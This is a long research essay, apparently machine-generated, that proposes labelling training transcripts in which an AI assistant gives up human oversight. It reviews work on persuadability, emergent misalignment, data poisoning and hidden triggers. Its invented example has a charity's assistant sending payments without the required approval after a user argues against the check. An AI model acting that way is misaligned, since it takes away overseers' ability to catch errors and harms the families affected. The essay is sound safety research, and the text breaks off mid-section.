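# Inoculation prompting for training transcripts in which models give up human oversight

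## Transcripts of models giving up oversight, and two meanings of "inoculation"

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a language model on examples of bad behaviour without making that behaviour the model's default. The trainer adds an instruction to each example that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out once the model is in use. Researchers have tried this on cheating in programming tasks, flattery and several other faults. One proposal would extend it to conversations in which an AI model supports human oversight, then gives it up because somebody argues against it. Human oversight means people's ability to monitor, correct, retrain or shut down an AI system.

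Here is an invented example of such a conversation. A relief charity uses an AI assistant to prepare cash payments, and a staff member approves each batch before the money goes out. A user asks whether the assistant will keep waiting for that approval. The assistant says it will, because a person should be able to stop a wrong payment. The user then argues that the approvers make mistakes too, and that every hour of delay leaves families without food. The assistant says the user is right and that it will send the next batch without approval.

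This is a yielding transcript. In a resisting transcript, the assistant would hear the same argument and keep waiting for approval. The user is right that approvers make mistakes and that delay hurts people. The assistant could have agreed with both points and kept the approval step. It could also have told the charity that its approvals were too slow. But neither point shows that the assistant may remove the check on its own because someone in the chat told it to.

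### Why developers want models to keep supporting oversight

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks them not to undermine human oversight, even where oversight seems to conflict with their other values and "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". This seems odd at first, because we usually want people to act on the arguments they find strongest.

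Training is imprecise, and it shapes a model's values and its judgement of arguments together. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification of their behaviour, includes in its specification the concern that flawed training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model knowing. Such a model would weigh arguments by those same values, so the model that most needs checking might be the one most convinced by an argument for skipping the check. Its confidence would therefore be weak evidence that skipping the check was safe. For this reason, *SIGMA*'s specification treats oversight as a fixed limit that "seemingly compelling arguments" should not move.

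*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers what goals a model would have after learning to predict text, then to answer questions, then to act in the world on tasks such as coding. It uses this question to explain why a model should let people change its values.

Under this policy, families wait needlessly if the batch is correct and the approver is asleep. Anthropic accepts such drawbacks, but it does not hold that oversight ultimately matters more than ethics. When it announced the constitution, Anthropic explained that it puts safety first during the current period of AI development because current models can do harm through mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of context.

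OpenAI reaches a similar position through different reasoning. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the specification and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In the October 2025 edition of the specification, OpenAI (2025) adds that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. The relief assistant also fails this standard, because it acted on its own estimate of a real benefit to families when the charity had given that decision to a member of staff.

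### How a model comes to imitate a transcript

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Write $x$ for everything that comes before a reply, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the pieces of text (tokens) that make up the reply, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss

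$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which amounts to making each token of the given reply more probable after that prompt. Nothing in the formula records whether the trainer approves of the reply. If a trainer wants a transcript to serve as a warning, the warning has to be somewhere in the text.

*Inoculation prompting*, a post that announced the first two papers on the technique, illustrates this with a programming example. Suppose every solution in a dataset cheats by writing the expected test results into the code. Fine-tuning a model on that dataset will by default teach it to cheat in the same way.

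In the relief transcript, $x$ contains the charity's set-up, the first exchange and the user's argument, and $y$ is the decision to send the money. Trainers commonly use all of the assistant's replies as targets, so the model is trained to support the approval step and then, a turn later, to drop it.

### Where yielding transcripts come from, and why anyone would keep them

A developer that trains on logged user chats will probably collect some in which a persistent user persuaded the assistant to give up oversight. Red-team testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and they produce such a transcript whenever they argue it out of a safeguard. Conversations between AI agents can also include cases where one agent persuades another to stop waiting for human approval, and perhaps no person ever reads them. Fiction also contains many machines that decide their controllers are in the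 way.

Developers also generate conversations deliberately. Anthropic uses Claude to write training data for later Claude models, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant. If the generating model gives up human oversight in one of these conversations, the transcript ends up in a dataset meant to teach the opposite. More generally, Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how a current model can pass its behaviour on to a future one through synthetic data, or through text later used in pretraining, without anyone choosing this.

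Deleting these transcripts is the obvious remedy, and probably the right one when they contain nothing else worth training on. But the argument about approval may take up two turns at the end of forty turns of competent payment work, which deletion would also remove. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied datasets that mix good and bad behaviour in this way. In one, the correct answer to every maths problem matched the user's guess, so the examples taught both mathematics and agreement with the user. They note that the standard remedy, better supervision of the training data, can be difficult or expensive.

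A developer also can't assume that a few transcripts in which a model gives up oversight will have no effect among millions of other examples. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chats in which a model advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced one type of misbehaviour in its tests to zero. That result concerns good examples, but it suggests that a small number of bad ones could also have an effect.

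### The proposal

The proposal leaves every word of the yielding transcript as it is and puts an instruction, the label, in front of it. The label asks for the yielding. It could present the yielding as a part to play:

> "Play an assistant that agrees to keep a human approval step, then abandons the step when the user argues against it."

Or it could present it as giving in to manipulation:

> "Let the user manipulate you in this conversation. Defend the human approval step at first, then give in to the argument against it."

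The developer fine-tunes the model on the labelled transcripts and then deploys it without the label. The developer hopes that when a user at the charity makes the same argument, without an instruction to yield, the assistant will keep waiting for approval. The label contains no reason to wait, so any such reason has to come from the model's earlier training or from other examples in the training mix.

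The role-play label attributes giving up oversight to a character, while the manipulation label presents it as a failure that the trainer has asked to see. One of these descriptions is true of some transcripts, since a story about a machine is a performance and many red-team sessions are manipulation. A logged chat is harder to label honestly because nobody asked the assistant to play a part and the user may have been sincere.

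Both wordings have precedents. Wichers and colleagues added instructions that openly requested cheating, to keep models from learning to cheat on programming tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used a role-play instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", on data that could lead a model to identify itself as Hitler. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the effect depends on what the instruction means, and that more specific and accurate descriptions worked better for hidden triggers. The two labels above therefore describe the whole conversation, first the support and then the surrender.

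The method also assumes that someone knows which transcripts need a label. Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation that the trainer must know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Red-team transcripts are easy to identify because the testers record their successes, but finding the relevant passages in long logs of agents talking to one another could be most of the work.

A search of the literature in December 2026 found no published statement or test of this exact proposal. The nearest relatives are more general. *Inoculate Everything*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests putting a description of the context in front of all training text. Its simplest example tells the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI and then asks it to continue a "document of unknown quality". That warns the model about the source, whereas a label requests a particular behaviour. The post offers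 the idea without experiments, and it raises a difficulty that would apply to yielding transcripts too. If bad examples are common enough in some setting, the model may learn that bad behaviour belongs to the setting and pay little attention to the added text. (Imagine a dataset in which almost every conversation about approval steps ends with the assistant skipping one.)

A comment under *Inoculation prompting* comes closer in form. It sketches "anti-constitutional training", in which a model trains on malicious behaviour under malicious instructions and on good behaviour under benign ones. Ordinary training with added, labelled transcripts of models yielding to an argument would be a narrow case of this, with yielding in place of malice.

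### The older meaning of inoculation

Psychologists used the word "inoculation" long before language models existed, for something quite different. In attitudinal inoculation, a person meets weakened arguments against a belief, together with refutations, and so becomes better able to resist stronger arguments later. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared this to giving a weakened virus to someone raised in a germ-free environment. He reasoned that because people tend to avoid arguments against what they believe, they have had no practice in defending their most widely shared beliefs, even though they are very confident of them.

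McGuire tested the idea on 168 psychology students and four health truisms, such as the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. Some students read a supportive defence, which gave reasons for the belief. Others read a refutational defence, which raised two objections and answered them in detail, and some read both. An attack of about 600 words came before or after the defence, and the order made little difference. On a 15-point scale, students who read neither a defence nor an attack rated the beliefs at 12.44, and students who read only the attack rated them at 9.94. The refutational defence kept belief at about 12.2 when the attack used the objections students had seen answered. When the attack used new objections, belief fell to about 9.8, no better than with no defence. Students who read both kinds of defence rated the beliefs at about 11.5 after an attack with new objections.

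Two earlier studies, both of which left days between the defence and the attack, had found that refutations did protect people against new objections. McGuire guessed that a person whose belief has been shaken looks for support, and that this takes time.

The basic finding has held up. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, with 679 students in the Netherlands. After a strong attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read refuted objections, by 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments, and by 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand. But on one of the two topics, the value of antibiotics, reading refuted objections did not clearly protect belief better than reading nothing.

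Writers on AI also use "inoculation" in this older sense. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) applies it to people who use AI, and argues that they learn to distrust a chatbot's errors by encountering some with guidance.

The two kinds of inoculation would change the relief transcript differently. A trainer who followed McGuire would rewrite the ending so that the assistant hears the argument about fallible approvers, explains what is wrong with it and keeps the approval step. Refutation training means training a model on responses like this, which answer arguments against oversight or decline to act on them. A trainer who used inoculation prompting would keep the original ending, in which the argument stays at full strength and unanswered and the assistant still sends the money. The trainer would add an instruction to give up oversight, so that the assistant appears to do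 so because of the instruction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away, because the instruction already makes the response likely and training therefore does less to build the behaviour into the model. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes the same technique as turning a misaligned action into a benign one during training.

A model trained only on labelled transcripts of yielding has never seen a reply to the user's argument. If it later holds out, it relies on whatever support for oversight it already had. Refutation training supplies replies, but McGuire's results are weak evidence for how well their effect would generalize in a model. His theory depends on a person feeling that a belief is under threat and looking for reasons to support it, and supervised fine-tuning has no obvious counterpart to that search.

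## What a model learns from yielding transcripts left unchanged

Because a label gives a model no reasons to resist, it matters how firmly the model already supports oversight and how much harm training on the same transcripts without a label would do.

### How readily models give way to argument

A search in December 2026 found no study of how often arguments persuade models to give up human oversight. Researchers have measured how models respond to arguments on other subjects, mainly facts and opinions, and mostly in models that have since been replaced.

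Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a piece of text is hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, although the smaller models may have been less sure. GPT-4o then wrote messages that argued for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and each model received up to four turns of these messages. After every turn, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt that allowed only "yes" or "no" and was kept out of the conversation. This check would reveal when a model rejected an argument in its reply but still switched its answer.

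The table gives the percentage of questions on which four turns of persuasion had not turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
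| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Llama 3.2-3B barely resisted, and 82.5% of its changes came at the first persuasive turn. But larger models did not always resist more. The smaller Qwen model held out more often than one ten times larger, and the gap came entirely from the medical and hateful-text questions. Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that larger models may become more agreeable through more extensive alignment training. They also asked models to state their confidence with each answer, because this kind of reflection helps people hold on to their views, but doing so made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

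A developer who searches chat logs for explicit statements of surrender will probably miss some cases, because the relief assistant could politely disagree with the user about the approvers and still send the money.

Real users can also shift a model's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues recruited 266 people, two thirds of whom debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The model started on the side opposite to the participant's. On a five-point scale, its position moved by 1.19 points on average, while the participants' positions moved by 0.87, not much more than the 0.75 among people who had only read a statement. When the model also had personal details about the participant, it moved by 1.48 points. The researchers had assigned its starting position through a prompt, so some of this movement could be a return to what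 GPT-4o would normally say. That weakens the comparison with values learned in training, but the assistant might also get the charity's approval rule through a prompt.

How a user pushes a model affects how clearly the transcript shows it yielding. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models facing a simulated user with a definite view started with a different position and ended up agreeing with the user in 44.0% of conversations. They conceded points immediately in a debate, but when asked direct questions they resisted somewhat at first and then gradually gave in. Only the slower pattern produces a transcript in which the model clearly yields, supporting oversight at the start and giving it up by the end.

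Newer models also yield, some more often than others. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and safety-related requests for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%. These figures count any change of position, so they would include shifts toward more caution.

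Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed in about 40% of cases, much more often than its stated positions did. Stated positions tended to change early in a conversation, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The relief assistant gives up oversight by using a payment tool, so a developer who only asked for its opinion of the approval step could underestimate the problem.

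*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) contains the test closest to oversight itself. It uses 90 questions that attack a model's knowledge, values, reasoning or identity with philosophical arguments. In one, the model first considers whether its commitment to avoiding harm is reasonable. A user then cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that the commitment is only a story made up after the fact, and so should not bind the model. After one such argument, models gave in at least partly on between 23.3% and 86.7% of the questions, and completely on between 1.1% and 12.2%. The distinction between holding firm and partly giving in is unclear, since two human annotators agreed on it for only 70% of a sample.

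Models that resisted one argument did not always resist the next. Nemotron 3 Super 120B gave ground least often overall, but Au and Noronha found that its position worsened in 31.6% of cases when a longer conversation added another argument. Llama 3.3-70B gave ground more often at first and then recovered in 47.0% of cases.

Persuasion also affects reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that it raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across three of these models, a smaller rise than in an older model.

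AI agents talking to each other may give up oversight even without a determined persuader. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that models in conversation with one another became more agreeable over about twenty turns. Measured agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688, and rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. Two agents that start by disagreeing about an approval step might end up agreeing to skip it.

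These tests don't measure how often models give up human oversight. Developers train models to support oversight, so models may yield less readily on it than on a question about medical research. Still, models yield to argument often enough in these tests that large chat logs are likely to contain some yielding transcripts.

### What imitation could teach

If the developer fine-tunes a model on the relief transcript and a few hundred others like it, without labels, the model could learn to drop an approval step when somebody points out that approvers make mistakes. It could learn to give way to any user who keeps pushing. Or it could learn that an assistant may set oversight aside whenever it sees a good enough reason, even if nobody has argued for doing so.

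All of these traits would make the training replies more probable, so the training loss alone may not separate them. They would lead to different behavior in situations the transcripts don't cover. A tester could check for a general habit of giving way by playing a student who insists on a wrong sum and seeing whether the model agrees. To check for a broader disregard for oversight, the tester could give an agent a slow task and see whether it switches off the activity log to save time.

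A few hundred conversations about payments could change how a model treats activity logs, since fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour has produced stranger results. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks. Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

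Some evidence suggests that the broad lesson is also easier to learn. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that narrow and broad misalignment have separate internal representations and that fine-tuning produces the broad one by default. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to see whether training could teach a narrower lesson. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

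But the damage was uneven across test questions. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict the damage on each question from the model's internal activity on that question before the narrow fine-tuning began. A model's existing associations therefore seem to influence where the effects of bad training spread, so we can't infer exactly what yielding transcripts would do from a result about insecure code.

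Training on transcripts like the relief assistant's may have a milder effect, and I would be surprised if it made a model praise Nazis. Unrequested insecure code suggests malice or carelessness, but the relief assistant appears to act out of concern for hungry families. It also begins by supporting the approval step, and training can reinforce that support too.

A model can become harder to oversee without becoming malicious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 examples of an AI saying it was conscious and had feelings. The examples included no views on shutdown or monitoring, but afterwards the model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning and asked for more autonomy. When a simulated user invited it to edit a proposal for such monitoring, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring.

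The model stayed cooperative and acted on these preferences only when explicitly asked. Two open-weight models shifted in the same directions but less strongly. This effect is weaker than emergent misalignment but more closely related to yielding transcripts. It makes it more plausible that training a model to override one approval step for a kind reason could change its attitude to other forms of oversight.

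Different models might also learn different things from the same transcripts. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) studied fine-tuning on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation. It measured several responses to user pressure separately, including accuracy when the user states an opinion and willingness to update an answer. These responses did not all change together, and the pattern differed across base models. A developer therefore could not safely infer that a model still supports oversight from the fact that it holds to its arithmetic answers under pressure.

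Of the three lessons, models seem most likely to learn a general habit of yielding, because they already yield so often that training would only have to strengthen an existing tendency. This is a guess, and comparing models trained on yielding transcripts about several kinds of oversight would give better evidence.

### Whether good data would drown out the bad

*Conditional misalignment* tested whether good examples can offset bad ones, both by mixing the two and by training on good examples afterwards. Whether a handful of yielding transcripts would matter in a large dataset of good behaviour is a similar question.

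In one experiment, Jan Dubiński and colleagues built datasets of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. They then asked models fine-tuned on this data eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these two questions.

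The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any of these proportions, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. Good data made the problem harder to find in the other model.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful chat mixed with 20% insecure code, and the model looked almost completely well behaved on the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%. This is conditional misalignment, bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the training data or the label.

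Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points, from 25.0%. On the standard questions, the rate stayed below 0.4% at every mixture up to 90%. A developer who relied on those questions would have seen almost no difference between a model trained mostly on insecure code and one trained mostly on helpful chat.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Under the coding prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, though that was about ten times the rate without the prompt. The clearest failures came on two of the eight questions.

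This is encouraging for a developer who plans to finish with a lot of good training, but that training may need to resemble the model's later work. *Conditional misalignment* also describes a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning (practising tasks for rewards). Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The relief assistant sends payments, so good behaviour in ordinary chat would be weak evidence about how it handles the approval step.

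Good data can even strengthen a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts. The name had become a trigger, a cue that switches on an otherwise absent behaviour.

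The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that gave a user named Michael outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then answered Michael's unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users modern bird names raised that rate to 71.9%.

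Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad examples, the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so training can attach the behaviour to either. It tends to attach it to the task, and nothing then shows up in an ordinary chat about something else. Good examples of the same task without the trigger rule out that explanation and leave the trigger. The model predicts the strength of the behaviour on chat prompts with the trigger as

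$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and good examples, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the good examples match the bad ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists attaching the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched good examples raises it to about 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones ($q = 0$) leaves it at 0.03.

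The formula is only a sketch. It can't explain why enough bad examples sometimes worked without any good ones, and the language experiments used two small models. Earlier work on deliberately poisoned data, which Clarke and colleagues summarise, has also produced mixed results. In one study, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. In another, poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data used in training failed to create a trigger that worked everywhere. Nobody has found the corresponding threshold for yielding transcripts.

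In the yielding transcripts, the obvious cue for giving way is a user arguing against oversight. Most good training data contains no such argument. Thousands of conversations in which the assistant processes payments and waits for approval would teach it to wait when nobody objects, which the opening turns of the yielding transcripts already teach. Those conversations would include no examples of the assistant still waiting for approval after a user argues against it, so they would not counter the lesson to give way.

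This cue is more worrying than fish or Python strings, which many users will never mention, because the behaviour would appear just when someone was trying to talk the assistant out of a safeguard. Testers could also easily miss it. If a tester asked whether the assistant would wait for approval, it would probably say yes, as it does at the start of the relief transcript. To find the behaviour, the tester would have to press the argument for several turns and then check whether the money had gone out.

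## How an inoculation prompt changes what is learned

A developer adds the label so that in this last check, where the user argues for several turns and no label is present, the model leaves the money where it is. The experiments so far concern other behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or cheating on programming tests, and they show more clearly when the method works than why.

### The procedure

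The developer starts with a dataset $\{(x, y)\}$ of prompts and replies, inserts the label into each prompt $x$ to get $x'$, and leaves each reply $y$ unchanged. The developer then fine-tunes the model on $\{(x', y)\}$ with the usual loss. Once the model is in use, it gets prompts $x$ without the label.

Tan and colleagues put the inoculation instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Wichers and colleagues put it in the user's message because, in early trials, the model learned less of the intended skill when the instruction was in the system prompt. They sometimes added an opposite instruction at test time, such as a request for a general solution to a programming problem. Using only that test-time instruction, without changing the training, worked less well in all their settings. So telling the deployed assistant to wait for approval would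 probably not make up for training it on transcripts without an inoculation prompt.

Both groups worked mainly with single questions and answers. In the relief transcript, the decision that the label has to explain may come forty turns later, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether the label's influence lasts that long.

### Why an expected reply teaches less

Tan and colleagues explain the effect by saying that the instruction makes the training replies less surprising to the model. Instructing a model to behave in a certain way makes it more likely to produce replies with that behaviour, so training on those replies changes the model less.

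Suppose the assistant's only choice, at the end of the relief conversation, is whether to send the money or wait. Before training, it sends the money with probability $p = 0.02$ under the plain prompt and $p = 0.60$ under the label. The loss on the transcript's reply is $-\ln p$, which is 3.91 without the label and 0.51 with it.

Now let one number, the logit $z$, determine the choice through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The push that training exerts on the logit is the rate at which the loss falls as $z$ rises:

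$$-\frac{d(-\ln p)}{dz} = 1 - p.$$

This push is 0.98 without the label and 0.40 with it. The push shrinks as the model learns, so it also helps to know how far the logit must move in total before the model sends the money 95% of the time in its own training setting.

| | Training without the label | Training with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sending the money before training | 0.02 | 0.60 |
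| Loss on the reply | 3.91 | 0.51 |
| First push on the logit | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Total change in the logit to reach 0.95 | 6.84 | 2.54 |

If the whole change of 2.54 carried over to the plain prompt, the assistant would send the money about 21% of the time when nobody had asked it to yield. That is far below 95%, but about ten times the rate before training. If only half of the change carried over, the figure would be about 7%. Lower surprise alone therefore isn't enough to keep the rate near its starting level in this example. For that, either the label has to elicit the behaviour more than 60% of the time, or much of what the model learns has to stay tied to the label.

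The example is simplified. A real reply contains many tokens, and a label might make "you're right" much more likely while barely affecting the command that sends the payment. A real model also has no separate logit for this choice. Training changes weights it uses for everything, so the same push can have different effects depending on the rest of the prompt. Common training algorithms also rescale these pushes, so a push less than half as strong may not produce a step less than half as long.

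*Anatomy of Post-Training* expresses the idea for whole replies. It measures how much the instruction helps to predict a reply by

$$\log \pi_0(y \mid x') - \log \pi_0(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the model's probabilities before training. In the relief example this is $\ln 30$, or about 3.40.

### Separating two habits

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these examples also answers unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, the model answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters. The training data contained no English answers in capitals, so the instruction alone separated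 the two traits.

The separation was imperfect. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when the test prompt asked it to be concise, but only 35% without that request.

In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any added instruction, the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model answered new questions in French. When they instead added the French instruction to the French half, it answered in Spanish.

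This experiment is the closest of these to a dataset in which the model gives up oversight in only some transcripts. But its unlabelled French answers showed the model how to respond to the same kind of question without an instruction. To provide equivalent examples, a developer would have to include transcripts in which the model resists, since ordinary payment conversations never reach the argument about approvers.

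Tan and colleagues also tried the method on the insecure code dataset, which produces emergent misalignment. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, and the trained model gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The same sentence worked for two other datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music.

However, the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was gone. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction described broad malice and not the narrow habit of writing insecure code. They considered this a success, since they treated the coding behaviour as the task to learn. For the relief charity, the same result would be a failure, because the developer wants to avoid the narrow habit of sending money without approval. An instruction about general malice might keep the assistant from turning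 hostile but still leave it skipping approvals.

The content of the instruction mattered. A specific version, which stated that the model's code often had a subtle error, also prevented most of the broad misalignment. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which mentioned writing code but no errors, did not prevent it, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. Instructions that mentioned "malice" worked better than ones that only mentioned being "evil".

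An instruction can also work on a dataset that the developer has not sorted. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure coding examples, each with a trigger string in the user's request, with 6,000 secure ones. They gave all 12,000 the same opening sentence, which described an assistant that was malicious only when an unusual token appeared. This greatly reduced the trigger's effect under ordinary system prompts. A sentence that described the assistant as malicious without mentioning a token worked much less well, perhaps because it was false for half of the examples. By analogy, a developer who couldn't find every transcript in which the assistant gives in might add an instruction to all the payment conversations, asking the assistant to drop the approval step only if the user argues against it.

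### What the model has to know already

The placebo results suggest that an instruction works through its meaning. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model new meanings.

Researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers preceded by "You are Alice", and the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they replaced "You are Alice" with "You are a helpful assistant" in this second round, the model began speaking German as Bob too. The German also spread when they kept "You are Alice" but skipped the first round of training. The Alice prompt had kept the German from spreading only because the model had already learned that Alice speaks German.

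A version with Spanish and capitals gave a less clear result. The researchers first trained the model to associate Alice with capitals and Bob with Spanish, then trained it on capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was clearly weaker than a plain instruction to use capitals.

For yielding transcripts, this favours labels in ordinary language over invented codes, at least for a model that has never seen the code. But if earlier training has made a model refuse any request to give up oversight, the label may not make yielding much more likely, and the transcript will still be surprising to the model.

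### Cheating, insults and a rule for choosing instructions

Wichers and colleagues asked whether a model could still gain skill from examples that also taught a fault. They trained Qwen 2 7B, a base model (one trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions), on Python problems whose solutions all cheated by returning the exact value that the visible test expected. They counted the model's solution to a problem as correct only if it also passed two tests hidden from the model.

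The researchers added instructions such as a request for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. With two of the four instructions, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example cheated. They think it learned Python syntax and the habit of following instructions from these examples. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one not to write in C#, did much worse.

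Their experiment on toxic language used replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. They selected replies that were both persuasive and hostile, then trained the same base model on them with prompts that asked for hostility. Four of five instructions lowered the harassment score below what a test-time safety instruction achieved, and the models that improved became slightly more persuasive. Strong wording ("very mean and disrespectful") worked better than a mild request for a harassing reply. Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work.

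These comparisons led to a rule for choosing an instruction before training. The developer gives each candidate to the untrained model, measures how much of the unwanted behaviour it brings out, and picks the one that brings out the most. Wichers and colleagues checked how well this measurement predicted protection after training, using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. The correlation was 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 both for cheating in the model Mixtral and for sycophancy on maths problems.

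The rule is useful but rough, and it failed entirely for the Qwen 2 base model. None of the candidate prompts elicited any cheating before training, yet training with them reduced cheating. Wichers and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's inability to follow instructions at that stage. The surprise account could still hold here if the prompts made cheating more likely, but not enough for any to appear in a sample.

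The charity's developer could apply the rule by giving the current assistant the user's argument under each of several labels and counting how often the assistant sends the money.

Longer training may weaken the protection. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary experiments on cheating and the Reddit replies. They guess that training gradually overrides what the instruction originally meant to the model, and they suggest mixing in examples that maintain the model's general ability to follow instructions.

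### A mathematical sketch

Wichers and colleagues also give a simple model of how an instruction changes training. In shorter notation than theirs, let $a_0$ be the strength of a trait under the plain prompt before fine-tuning, and $a_s$ its strength when the instruction $s$ is added. Let $b_0$ and $b_s$ be the same two strengths after fine-tuning with the instruction.

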